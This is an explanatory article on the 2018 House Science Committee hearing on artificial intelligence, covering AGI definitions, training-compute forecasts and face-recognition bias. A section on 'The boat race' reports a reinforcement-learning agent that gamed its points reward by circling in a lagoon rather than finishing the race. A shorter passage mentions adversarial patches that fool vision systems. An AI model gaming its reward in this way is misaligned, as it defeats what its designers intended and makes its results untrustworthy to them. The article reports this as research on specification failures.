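# Greg Brockman and Fei-Fei Li at the 2018 House Science hearing on artificial intelligence

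## The hearing and the people who spoke

On June 26, 2018, two subcommittees of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology heard three witnesses at a joint hearing called "Artificial Intelligence – With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility." Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organization, told members that machines able to do most of what people can do might arrive sooner than commonly expected. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for Congress, thought such machines were decades away, if they came at all. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, talked mostly about effects of artificial intelligence (AI) that people could already see. The hearing is of interest today largely because the transcript shows what a founder of OpenAI told Congress four years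 before it released ChatGPT in late 2022.

The witnesses gave their views in a spoken statement of about five minutes, a longer written statement, a question session, and written answers sent in afterward. The official record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), prints those written answers in Appendix I. Emphasis and detail differ among the four, so it matters which one a quotation comes from.

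### Narrow AI, general AI and neural networks

According to the House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), a one-page memo from the majority staff, the hearing's purpose was to understand the state of the technology and "the difference between narrow and general intelligence." The hearing was also meant to cover research toward artificial general intelligence and what that might lead to.

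Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a limited set of tasks. In his spoken testimony, Persons gave examples that included tax software and face recognition. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the session, said that a machine that excels at poker could not parallel park a car. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, but speakers at the hearing defined it differently. Comstock spoke of intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks. Persons described intelligence on a par with that of humans, or possibly above it. Brockman used OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's definition concerns only results, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. A machine that reasoned only as well as a person would meet Persons's definition but not OpenAI's.

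In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman argued that people usually sort AI by how many tasks it can do, but that tasks also differ in difficulty. He said researchers who worked on harder problems had ended up building more general systems, because they let the machine learn more on its own instead of supplying the knowledge themselves. On that view, narrow and general AI lie on one spectrum, and ordinary progress on hard problems moves the field toward general AI.

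The technique behind this progress is the artificial neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes a signal to other units. In the simplest kind of training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training on enough labeled pictures, the network can sort pictures it has never seen. The same basic method, applied to recordings and their transcripts, produces a network that transcribes speech.

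In his written statement, Brockman traced this form of network to the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny ones. In 2012 a team that included Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, trained one large enough to beat every other method at categorizing images. Brockman wrote that accuracy on a standard test rose from 75% in 2011 to about 98% in 2017, compared with about 95% for people. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, said during questioning that the algorithms had not changed so much since then, but that the difference in computing power was "breathtaking."

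Brockman based his argument that AGI might come early mainly on the rapid growth of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

### The witnesses

The session ran from 10:37 a.m. to 12:24 p.m. in the Rayburn House Office Building. Comstock, a Virginia Republican, chaired the Subcommittee on Research and Technology, and Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, chaired the Subcommittee on Energy. The subcommittees' ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) were Democrats Daniel Lipinski of Illinois and Marc Veasey of Texas.

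Persons, who had degrees in fields ranging from nuclear physics to biomedical engineering, had led a GAO technology assessment of AI that came out in March 2018. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), summarized the assessment. When he spoke about general AI, he was therefore mostly relaying what a group of outside experts had told the GAO. Brockman noted in his written statement that OpenAI had taken part in the study, but he said during the question session that he did not know the report well enough to comment on it directly.

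Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before he helped found OpenAI. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced progress with OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day.

Li was a professor at Stanford, director of its AI laboratory and, since 2017, chief scientist of AI and machine learning at Google Cloud. In his *Statement of Greg Brockman*, given to a Senate panel in 2016, Brockman credited Li and her collaborators with launching the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2010 and said that the winning network of 2012 "kickstarted the current AI boom." At the House hearing, however, she appeared for AI4ALL, a nonprofit she had co-founded to bring high school students from underrepresented groups into AI research. She submitted her written statement,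 *House Science Committee Testimony*, on AI4ALL's letterhead.

Comstock mentioned Li's position at Google when she introduced her, but Li did not mention it in her spoken testimony. Only weeks earlier, Google employees had been in open dispute with the company over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. No member asked Li about it.

Li later described the morning of the hearing in "Pins and Needles in D.C.," the first chapter of her 2023 memoir (Macmillan). She recalls that it was a bad time for anyone in technology to preach optimism. The chapter mentions a general "techlash" but does not name Maven. She was more than halfway through a 21-month sabbatical from Stanford and working at Google, her first employer outside academia since her family's dry-cleaning shop, and she worried that people would take her for an industry insider. Her mother was in intensive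 care in Palo Alto, and Li had drafted much of her written testimony in a chair outside the room. She writes that she came with a single idea: "It matters what motivates the development of AI," and that motive must explicitly center on human benefit.

Evidence from the day of the hearing supports the account of her intentions in Li's memoir, which was written five years later and could have tidied them up in hindsight. A notice published that day by the nonprofit AI4ALL, *Fei-Fei Li speaks about AI on Capitol Hill*, gave her subject as the importance of human-centered AI, her name for an approach that considers people and the effects on them. Li also drew on her mother's illness in the question session, where she used the nurses she had been watching as an example of workers whom AI could assist without replacing.

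A fourth expert, Jaime Carbonell, director of the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, could not testify in person because of a medical emergency. Comstock entered his written testimony into the record. In it, Carbonell (2018) noted that he had worked in the field for more than 40 years. He also answered members' questions in writing after the hearing. Carbonell was the only university researcher on the panel without a company post, and he missed the live exchange about AGI.

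### How members framed the subject

Comstock opened by saying that "we are decades away" from AGI. She gave no source, though Persons gave a matching estimate a little later. She then quoted Elon Musk, who had called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and a far greater risk than North Korea. Musk had helped to fund Brockman's organization, OpenAI, but nobody mentioned this at the hearing. Comstock said that losing control of machines sounded farfetched to her, but she acknowledged that scientists were discussing it. She said her constituents had less existential worries about cybersecurity, privacy, the economy and jobs.

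She used the terms loosely. Toward the end of her statement, she praised the potential of "AGI" to help with "all of the issues we're dealing with today," which only makes sense if she meant AI in general.

Lipinski said AI was the stuff of dreams, but he strongly feared it could also be the stuff of nightmares. He wanted the hearing to move past Hollywood's version of AI and toward policy based on science. He was concerned about jobs, retraining and biased data, and saw questions about intelligent robots as "a little further down the line."

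Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee, said that by some accounts China was putting $7 billion into AI through 2030, and that the European Union had outlined a $24 billion public-private investment for 2018 to 2020. He compared these figures with the US Defense Department's unclassified AI spending of $600 million in 2016. The figures reflect his concern about foreign competition, but they are a poor measure of the gap because they cover different periods and kinds of spending. Weber made a similar case for the Department of Energy, whose Summit supercomputer had taken first place in the world ranking the day before. All three witnesses said yes when he later asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in "a really bad spot."

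Veasey, whose subcommittee dealt with energy, described sensors and software that could catch failures in turbines and power plants before they happened. He cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would create 2.3 million jobs by 2020. In his spoken remarks, he did not mention that Gartner also expected AI to eliminate 1.8 million jobs.

Twelve members asked questions, but few asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subject the charter had put first. Lipinski asked why Brockman and the GAO differed on how soon AGI might come. Veasey asked about doomsday scenarios. Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, said the real issue for her was general AI, and then asked about diversity and ethics centers. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, asked whether the machines would take tedious work or skilled work, and whether the witnesses meant robots or "a box that thinks."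 Members spent the rest of the time on topics such as schooling, Chinese espionage, the electric grid and university research.

Weber came closest to examining the idea of AGI itself when he read OpenAI's definition aloud from Brockman's written statement and asked how Brockman would define "most economically valuable work." Brockman replied that the field had not entirely agreed on a definition of AGI. He gave the examples of "starting companies or very high intellectual work" and cleaning up disaster sites, which people cannot do very well today. The list in his written statement is slightly different and includes making business deals and writing books.

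Neither list makes clear what "most" means. It could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most of the wages an economy pays, and machines could reach these thresholds at quite different times. If the definition includes work at the disaster site, AGI needs a capable body as well as a capable mind, and software that could run a company but not clear rubble might not qualify. Weber did not press the point and moved on to how anyone could train workers for jobs that were changing so fast.

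### Earlier hearings and the press

The June hearing was early compared with later ones on AI, but it was neither the first nor Brockman's first. He had testified at a Senate hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on November 30, 2016. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) gives the date and lists him as a witness. Senator Cruz chaired that hearing, and his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* described it as the first that Congress had devoted solely to AI. VentureBeat more cautiously called it one of the very first.

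General AI came up there too. Ted Cruz, referring to the *Terminator* films, asked whether anyone knew when Skynet would go online. According to Route Fifty (2016), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft answered that nothing of the kind was close to possible with current technology. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported that Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and considered it more important to work on questions people could answer now. In his written statement from 2016, Brockman gave no date. He wrote that the field was moving from narrow systems to general ones, by which he meant systems with "suites of different capabilities" that could improvise when they ran into trouble. This is a much lower standard than outperforming people at most valuable work. He also reminded senators that advanced AI had "seemed just around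 the corner for decades."

Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, appeared before a House Oversight subcommittee on April 18, 2018, ten weeks before the June hearing, in the third session of a series on AI. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) focuses on ethical norms, the workforce and measuring progress. It mentions AGI only in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organization's principles that Clark attached at the end and that contains OpenAI's later definition of AGI.

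AGI had appeared only in an attachment in 2016, but it was prominent from the start of the June 2018 hearing. The committee's staff had included research toward AGI in the hearing's stated purpose, and Brockman defined the term in his opening sentence. He also cited a measured trend to support the claim that AGI might come early, whereas in 2016 he had given a range of dates so wide that it could hardly guide a decision. This time a government scientist was also at the witness table and could respond to him.

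The patent news site IPWatchdog (2018) reported on the hearing two days later. Much of its report was about jobs and Chinese investment, but it also covered Lipinski's question, Brockman's figures on computing power and Persons's mildly skeptical reply. It pointed out the witnesses' ties to Google and Musk, which the committee members had not raised. The report contains two errors. It refers to Li's job at Google Cloud in the past tense, though she still held it, and it credits Brockman with comparing AI in the workplace to the arrival of the personal computer, a comparison the transcript attributes to Persons.

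## How soon general AI might come: computing trends and expert opinion

Brockman began his case for early AGI by telling the subcommittees that every AI system relies on data, algorithms and computing power, so the speed of progress depends on which of these is scarce.

Brockman thought data was becoming less scarce. Most neural networks learned from examples that people had labeled by hand, which is slow and costly. He wrote in his statement that newer systems could learn from unlabeled text or use computing power to make their own data. A lab that simulates a robot, for example, can generate as much practice data as its computing time allows. More computing could therefore make up for a shortage of data, and the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise. In his spoken testimony, Brockman said OpenAI expected this growth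 to continue for five more years using only proven hardware technologies.

Brockman was unsure about the remaining factor, algorithms. In an interview with VentureBeat shortly before the hearing, he said that everything OpenAI had made so far used simple ideas, and that nobody knew whether those ideas would break down. He concluded that the coming computing power, with some near-term improvement in algorithms, might or might not be enough for AGI, so nobody could confidently rule it out. In his written statement, he warned against too much confidence "in either direction."

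Brockman's argument is hard to refute because it is about how little anyone could know. It gives no date or probability. Its weak step is the inference from more computing power to more general ability. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the study behind his figures, says only that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably within many existing domains. A program that gets better at Go with more compute does not necessarily get better at other tasks, and Brockman offered no measurement of progress in general ability.

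### How OpenAI measured training compute

OpenAI published the study on May 16, 2018, six weeks before the hearing. The researchers chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Their chart therefore shows the largest users of compute, not typical research. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

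OpenAI estimated the computation used in training in two ways. If a paper described its network fully, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. It then tripled the result to include correcting the network as well as running it. If a paper left out those details, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the days of training, and usually assumed that the chips achieved a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the image network that Sutskever's team trained in 2012, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The second, based on two graphics cards running for five to six days, gives 0.0058. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show a 300,000-fold rise.

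The choice of endpoint matters more. The 300,000-fold figure compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, a program from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Multiplying AlexNet's compute by 300,000 puts AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days. Among the other systems for which OpenAI printed its arithmetic, the largest was Google's translation network, at about 79. Ending the comparison there would give a 14,000-fold rise, which is still enormous. AlphaGo Zero alone accounts for the remaining factor of twenty, and a developer with enough computers can generate unlimited practice games of Go.

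OpenAI also listed some recent results that had needed little compute. One was "Attention Is All You Need," the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. It was arguably the most consequential AI result of the period, but its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's and too little to appear on the chart.

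Brockman's numbers come from the first version of the study, which OpenAI later corrected. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, by the research group AI Impacts, quotes the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in computer chips. At the Moore's law pace, compute would have grown only 12-fold over the same period, a figure Brockman repeated to Lipinski. The corrected version gives doubling times of 3.4 months for compute and two years for Moore's law, and changes the 12-fold growth to 7-fold. The corrections slightly strengthen his point about how unusual the growth was. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The fast growth was thus a recent break from a half-century pattern, and six years of data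 could not show whether it would last.

### Where five more years would have led

A 300,000-fold rise in compute is about 18 doublings, which take 5.3 years at 3.5 months each. Another five years at that rate would add about 17.1 doublings, multiplying compute by roughly 145,000.

Brockman meant this literally, as his illustration for the members shows. He said the rise since 2012 was as if a phone battery that lasts a day had started to last 800 years, and that five years later it would last 100 million years. Multiplying 800 years by 145,000 gives 116 million years. He also mentioned "ten orders of magnitude" to Lipinski, which is roughly the product of the past and expected increases.

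Brockman was more cautious in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. He wrote that the trend would continue, but his five-year claim was only that current technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year." The OpenAI researchers were more cautious still, writing that cost would eventually limit the trend but that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

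AlphaGo Zero's 1,700 petaflop/s-days are about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying that by 145,000 gives roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations for the largest training run of about 2023. The research institute Epoch AI has since estimated how much computing developers actually used, in *Models over 1e25 FLOP* and, for Grok 4, in a summary of findings on its website.

| System | Year | Training compute (operations) | Shortfall against the trend's figure for 2023 |
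|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.5 × 10²³ | starting point |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 1,000-fold |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | about 400-fold |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 45-fold |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 40-fold |

Brockman's forecast was too high by a factor of several hundred to a thousand. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about seven times, not the 17 times he had forecast. Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 figure as low-precision, but no plausible error in that figure would account for the gap. Counting the five years from the hearing instead of from late 2017 would widen it.

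Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026. Developers now publish few details of their training runs, so larger ones may exist. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028. If that projection is right, the level that Brockman's trend implied for 2023 will arrive five years late.

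The main obstacle was cost. OpenAI's researchers believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars. If that hardware cost $5 million and prices stayed constant, 145,000 times as much would cost about $725 billion, not far below the researchers' $1 trillion figure for the world's yearly hardware budget. Chips would have had to become a hundred times cheaper in five years for the cost to fall to about $7 billion.

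Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth in compute "astoundingly fast" and considered what would happen if experiments kept growing at that rate. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, noted that Brockman had used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible, and objected that the same data could easily support the opposite view. Garfinkel reasoned that if researchers needed 300,000 times more compute to get from sorting photographs to winning at Go, then each advance had required far more compute than people had realized, and progress would slow once spending stopped growing so quickly. Growth had slowed by 2021. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the three years from 2018, after about ten in the three years before. Keeping up with the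 earlier trend would have taken a training run about 100 times larger than the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

Growth then picked up again. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Brockman was badly wrong about the amount but right that compute would keep growing far faster than Moore's law. Training compute rose more than 3,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, while doubling every two years would have given about a 15-fold increase.

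### A game and 7,000 books

Brockman's main example was OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. He wrote that it had reached a semi-professional level. Top human professionals have played for at least 12,000 hours, and the system played more than a hundred times that much each day, or 180 years of games. In the question session he said that this had required a cluster of around 10,000 machines.

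Brockman argued that complex strategy games start to capture aspects of the real world that chess and Go lack. Dota players see only part of the map and must plan over a long match. The Dota result is good evidence that a general method, a neural network learning by trial and error, can cope with such conditions. It is much weaker evidence about general machines, because the trained network could only play Dota. A game also supplies a score and a perfect simulator that can restart millions of times, and someone starting a company, one of Brockman's examples of what AGI would do, has neither of these.

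Brockman mentioned his other example in one sentence, saying that one of OpenAI's recent networks had "learned by reading 7,000 books," and no member asked about it. The network was almost certainly the first GPT, which OpenAI had released that month and which began the line of models that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it to predict text and then adapted it to various language tasks, so it was more relevant to generality than the game was.

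### What the experts had said

Persons relied instead on a two-day forum that the GAO held in July 2017 with help from the National Academy of Sciences. It brought together 21 people from universities, companies, government and nonprofits. GAO staff also reviewed the literature and consulted other experts.

Persons told the hearing that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all." In his written statement, which is in the full House Science Committee record, he wrote only that "some observers" thought general AI unlikely for decades, without the words "if at all." His spoken version turned the opinion of unnamed observers into a government scientist's estimate. Comstock had already told the room as fact that AGI was decades away. After the hearing, she asked the witnesses in writing how best to advance AGI research, and Persons replied that the GAO's assessment "did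 not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI." He never supplied a poll, a median date or a count of how many participants shared the doubt.

Lipinski was the only member to contrast the two views. According to the House Science Committee transcript, he asked Brockman why he differed from the GAO and whether the GAO was missing something. Brockman said that much of the debate was based on emotion or intuition, and returned to his compute figures. He said they did not mean that AGI would happen soon, only that for the next five years "we're in a fog" and cannot make confident projections. He compared the possible change to the agricultural revolution.

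Persons did not dispute the figures and agreed that computing, data and algorithms were advancing together, but said that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about the pace. He said that working with large, complex data sets was easier to talk about than to do, and that human intelligence was hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined or understood it. His experts expected AI to help people more than replace them. Lipinski, short of time, cut him off and turned to jobs.

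The two positions are compatible. Someone who gave AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2030 could call it unlikely for decades and also decline to rule it out. They disagreed about how much preparation a small or unknown chance deserves, but neither man gave a number that would have made this clear. Persons's point about defining intelligence also doesn't apply to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns only results.

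Carbonell, who was absent from the hearing, gave the most specific account of what was still missing. He wrote that a woman who can drive a car can manage a small truck after a brief, awkward adjustment. Software from a self-driving car might cause a disaster in the same truck, because the camera sits higher, which makes it misjudge distances, and the truck brakes and turns differently. The AI systems then in use could not adapt what they had learned as people do, and had to train again from scratch. Research on transfer learning aims to have a system determine what to keep, discard or modify between related tasks. Carbonell called it a small but important step toward AGI. Another such step was his own work on networks that determine their own structure, which researchers still designed by hand for each task.

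In his written answers he recommended that researchers stay largely on the existing path by solving the hard components of intelligence, spinning off useful applications to keep the funding coming, and gradually building up to something broader. He called true general intelligence "still distant" and thought the gradual route would leave "ample time" to weigh the ethics. He was right about transfer, since language models became general largely because what they learn from huge amounts of text carries over to other tasks. But much of that breadth came quickly, from training single large networks on general text, with less assembly of separate components than he had in mind.

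Foster praised the GAO's work but pointed out that Congress was hearing the views of a year-old forum, which in AI were already "dated a little bit." He was arguing for giving Congress faster technical advice, but his point also applies to the forecast, since AlphaGo Zero and the first GPT both appeared after the forum's 21 participants met.

### How the forecasts have fared

The five years of fog Brockman had described ended in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. AGI had not arrived. Compute had fallen far short of his projection, yet AI had advanced much further than most people expected in 2018. Better algorithms, the ingredient he had said he knew least about, are part of the explanation. OpenAI researchers found in *AI and efficiency* that the transformer beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, and estimated that AlphaZero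 matched AlphaGo Zero, from one year earlier, with eight times less.

The size of the largest training run has also become a poorer measure of progress. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Developers' total spending has kept rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

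In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. One institute's tasks are a small sample of the economy, but by that evidence AI did not yet meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, and Persons's estimate of "decades" has not strictly been proved wrong. For that estimate to be correct, AGI would have to arrive no earlier than 2038.

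## Which dangers deserve attention first: arguments about AGI and faults in working systems

Brockman could argue for preparing early without knowing when AGI would arrive. In his spoken testimony, he said the core danger of AGI was its potential to cause rapid change, and he described three ways this could happen. Machines could pursue misspecified goals, which fail to capture what their designers want. Malicious people could take control of systems already in use. Or the economy could grow out of control "for its own sake" and stop improving human lives.

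Brockman worried about speed because people might reach a bad outcome before they could see it coming. In his written statement, he predicted that the world after AGI would differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, though he gave no argument for this. He asked whether everyone would "remain meaningful actors in society," or only people in countries with powerful AGI or those who owned a share of the technology. He also warned that a military arms race toward AGI would create pressure to use a system before anyone had properly checked that it was safe.

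When Veasey asked about doomsday scenarios, Brockman compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He said the internet's builders forgot about security, people had spent 30 years trying to fix that, and the same thing could happen much faster with AGI. The comparison is a fair argument for starting early, but it also shows how hard that is, because an engineer in 1958 who wanted to secure the internet would have had no network to study. Persons agreed that there were risks and said they depended on the setting, so self-driving cars and financial services would have different ones. He also warned against being driven by science fiction.

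Brockman had some evidence for the danger of hijacked systems. He told Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, that researchers could already print a patch that made a computer vision system mistake one object for another. Someone could put one on a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. He gave no example of a runaway economy and no mechanism that would produce one. He had an experiment that supported his concern about misspecified goals, but he described it only after the hearing.

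### The boat race

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, sent all four experts the same written questions. One was whether people would create an algorithm that "will override data input." In his written answer, printed in the House Science Committee record, Brockman described a simulated boat race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the experiment in more detail. People play the video game CoastRunners to finish a race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score was a good enough stand-in for winning and used it to train a program by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program comes to favor whatever has earned it more reward. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they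 reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The program was working properly, but its designers had rewarded it for points when they wanted it to win the race, and circling earned more points than finishing. DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to reward shaping, the practice of giving a program small rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based," which means that each position on the course has a value that rises toward the finish, and the program is rewarded only for the change in value as it moves. Under that scheme, a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing, whereas targets that keep reappearing give it points on every lap.

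The researchers could have prevented this particular failure because progress along a racecourse is easy to measure. Nobody has a similar measure for writing a good book or running a company well, which is the kind of work Brockman expected AGI to do. OpenAI suggested that programs could learn from human demonstrations, from people's ratings of their behavior, or from many similar games, but cautioned that these methods could fail too. For example, a program that learned from racing games that leaving the road has minor consequences might apply that lesson where the consequences are serious.

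One game proves little about AGI. The boat harmed nobody, and the researchers could see the problem by watching it. The experiment shows that a program can satisfy a badly chosen goal in a way its designers never considered, without malice or disobedience. It leaves open how often this happens, whether it gets worse as systems become more capable, and whether the people in charge of an AGI would notice in time. Brockman claimed only that it pointed to "a potentially concerning safety risk."

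Dunn also asked whether anyone could guarantee against AI "psychopaths" such as Norman, an image-labeling system that MIT researchers had trained on frightening pictures. Carbonell called Norman a publicity stunt. Brockman wrote that it showed how sensitive a system is to its training data, and he warned against treating it as evidence that psychopathic traits might emerge in AI. Li also took it as a lesson about data, and faults that come from training data were central to her argument.

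### Li's human-centered AI

Human-centered AI, as Li set it out in her written statement, rests on three "pillars," each with an example from research.

Li argued that AI should draw more on human intelligence. A program in her lab had captioned a photograph "a man riding a horse" but missed that both were statues. She thought that systems trained on labeled examples lacked people's grasp of context and ability to learn from a few cases, and she wanted AI researchers to work more closely with neuroscientists and cognitive scientists. Models that accept images can now usually spot a statue, but that progress has come largely from more data and computing power, with little help from neuroscience.

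She also wanted AI to enhance people instead of replacing them. Infections caught in hospitals killed more than 90,000 people a year, she wrote, often because of simple human error. Her Stanford colleagues and Stanford Children's Hospital were exploring sensors that automatically track whether staff clean their hands, but she reported no results. Such sensors also monitor employees, so whether they help nurses or merely add supervision depends on how the hospital uses the data.

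Li's remaining pillar was concern for AI's effects on people, including bias, privacy and whether a system can explain its reasoning in parole hearings or loan decisions. Her best-measured evidence concerned these effects.

### The face study and later tests

Li wrote that "a recent study" had found widely used facial recognition software considerably more accurate on white, male faces than on darker-skinned or female ones. She did not name the study but almost certainly meant Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), published four months earlier. Timnit Gebru had been Li's doctoral student at Stanford.

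Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and about 86% of another. They then built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Google, where Li worked, had no comparable public product to test.

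| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

These error rates show why an overall accuracy figure can mislead. A company could truthfully have advertised its software as about 90% accurate even though it failed on roughly a third of darker-skinned women. The researchers also checked whether poor photographs explained the gap. South Africa's portraits were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types, and every error Microsoft's software made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

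Li's summary was wrong on one point. The software in the study labeled faces as male or female, which is a different task from face recognition, where software matches a face to an identity. Buolamwini and Gebru noted a 2012 finding by Klare and colleagues that recognition systems used by US law enforcement were less accurate for women and Black people. But they wrote that further work was needed to show whether the large gaps in their own test extended to other tasks.

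The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, did that work in 2019, testing face recognition on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from State Department, Department of Homeland Security and FBI databases. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), which reproduces the agency's announcement, reports that accuracy differed between demographic groups for most of the algorithms. Li had therefore been right about face recognition, although the study she seems to have meant did not test it.

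The gap looks larger or smaller depending on how one presents it. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that wrongly matched photographs of different people 0.1% of the time for Black women, ten times its rate for white men. The association, which represents the industry, stresses that both rates are tiny. But at 0.1%, comparing one woman's photograph with those of 100,000 similar women would produce about 100 false matches.

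NIST slides with test data up to 2026 report broad and lasting gains in accuracy since then, and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. Differences between groups remain a concern. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which has a table last updated in March 2025, shows how errors vary by age, sex and race. In age estimation, a separate task, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms.

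The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving a mistaken face match, as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Either better software or an officer comparing her with the video would have helped her.

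### Where bias comes from

Li told the hearing that a lack of diversity among developers would be one of the primary causes of bias in algorithms. Carbonell disagreed. When Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked him in writing whether the shortage of women and minorities in the field contributed to bias, he replied that it was "not the central problem" and that the training data was. A system trained only on crime reports, he wrote, might conclude that most activities are criminal, whatever the race or sex of the person who built it. He did think developers' backgrounds mattered, because they influence which problems researchers choose to study.

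*Gender Shades* fits Carbonell's account fairly well. Face datasets in use at the time contained few darker-skinned women, which points to the data as the cause, although the companies had not disclosed what they trained their software on. The two researchers who thought to run the test were Black women, which supports his point about the choice of problems. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people choose the data. Brockman answered yes to Rosen's question. He also cited a *Washington Post* analysis showing that smart speakers from Google and Amazon understood some accents better than others.

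### Tasks, jobs and AGI

Li argued that AI changes tasks within jobs and seldom replaces a whole job. She told Lipinski, drawing on her mother's stay in intensive care, that a nurse does hundreds of different tasks in a shift. In answer to Rohrabacher, she gave the example of charting, or typing patient records, which takes nurses away from patients and could be sped up by a voice assistant. She said it was very hard to imagine AI replacing the entire nursing profession, even on the most optimistic view of the technology.

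Changing tasks can still eliminate jobs. If software freed a quarter of every nurse's shift, a hospital with 100 nurses could have them spend a third more time on their remaining tasks, or do the same work with 75 nurses. The outcome depends on budgets and on how much care patients need.

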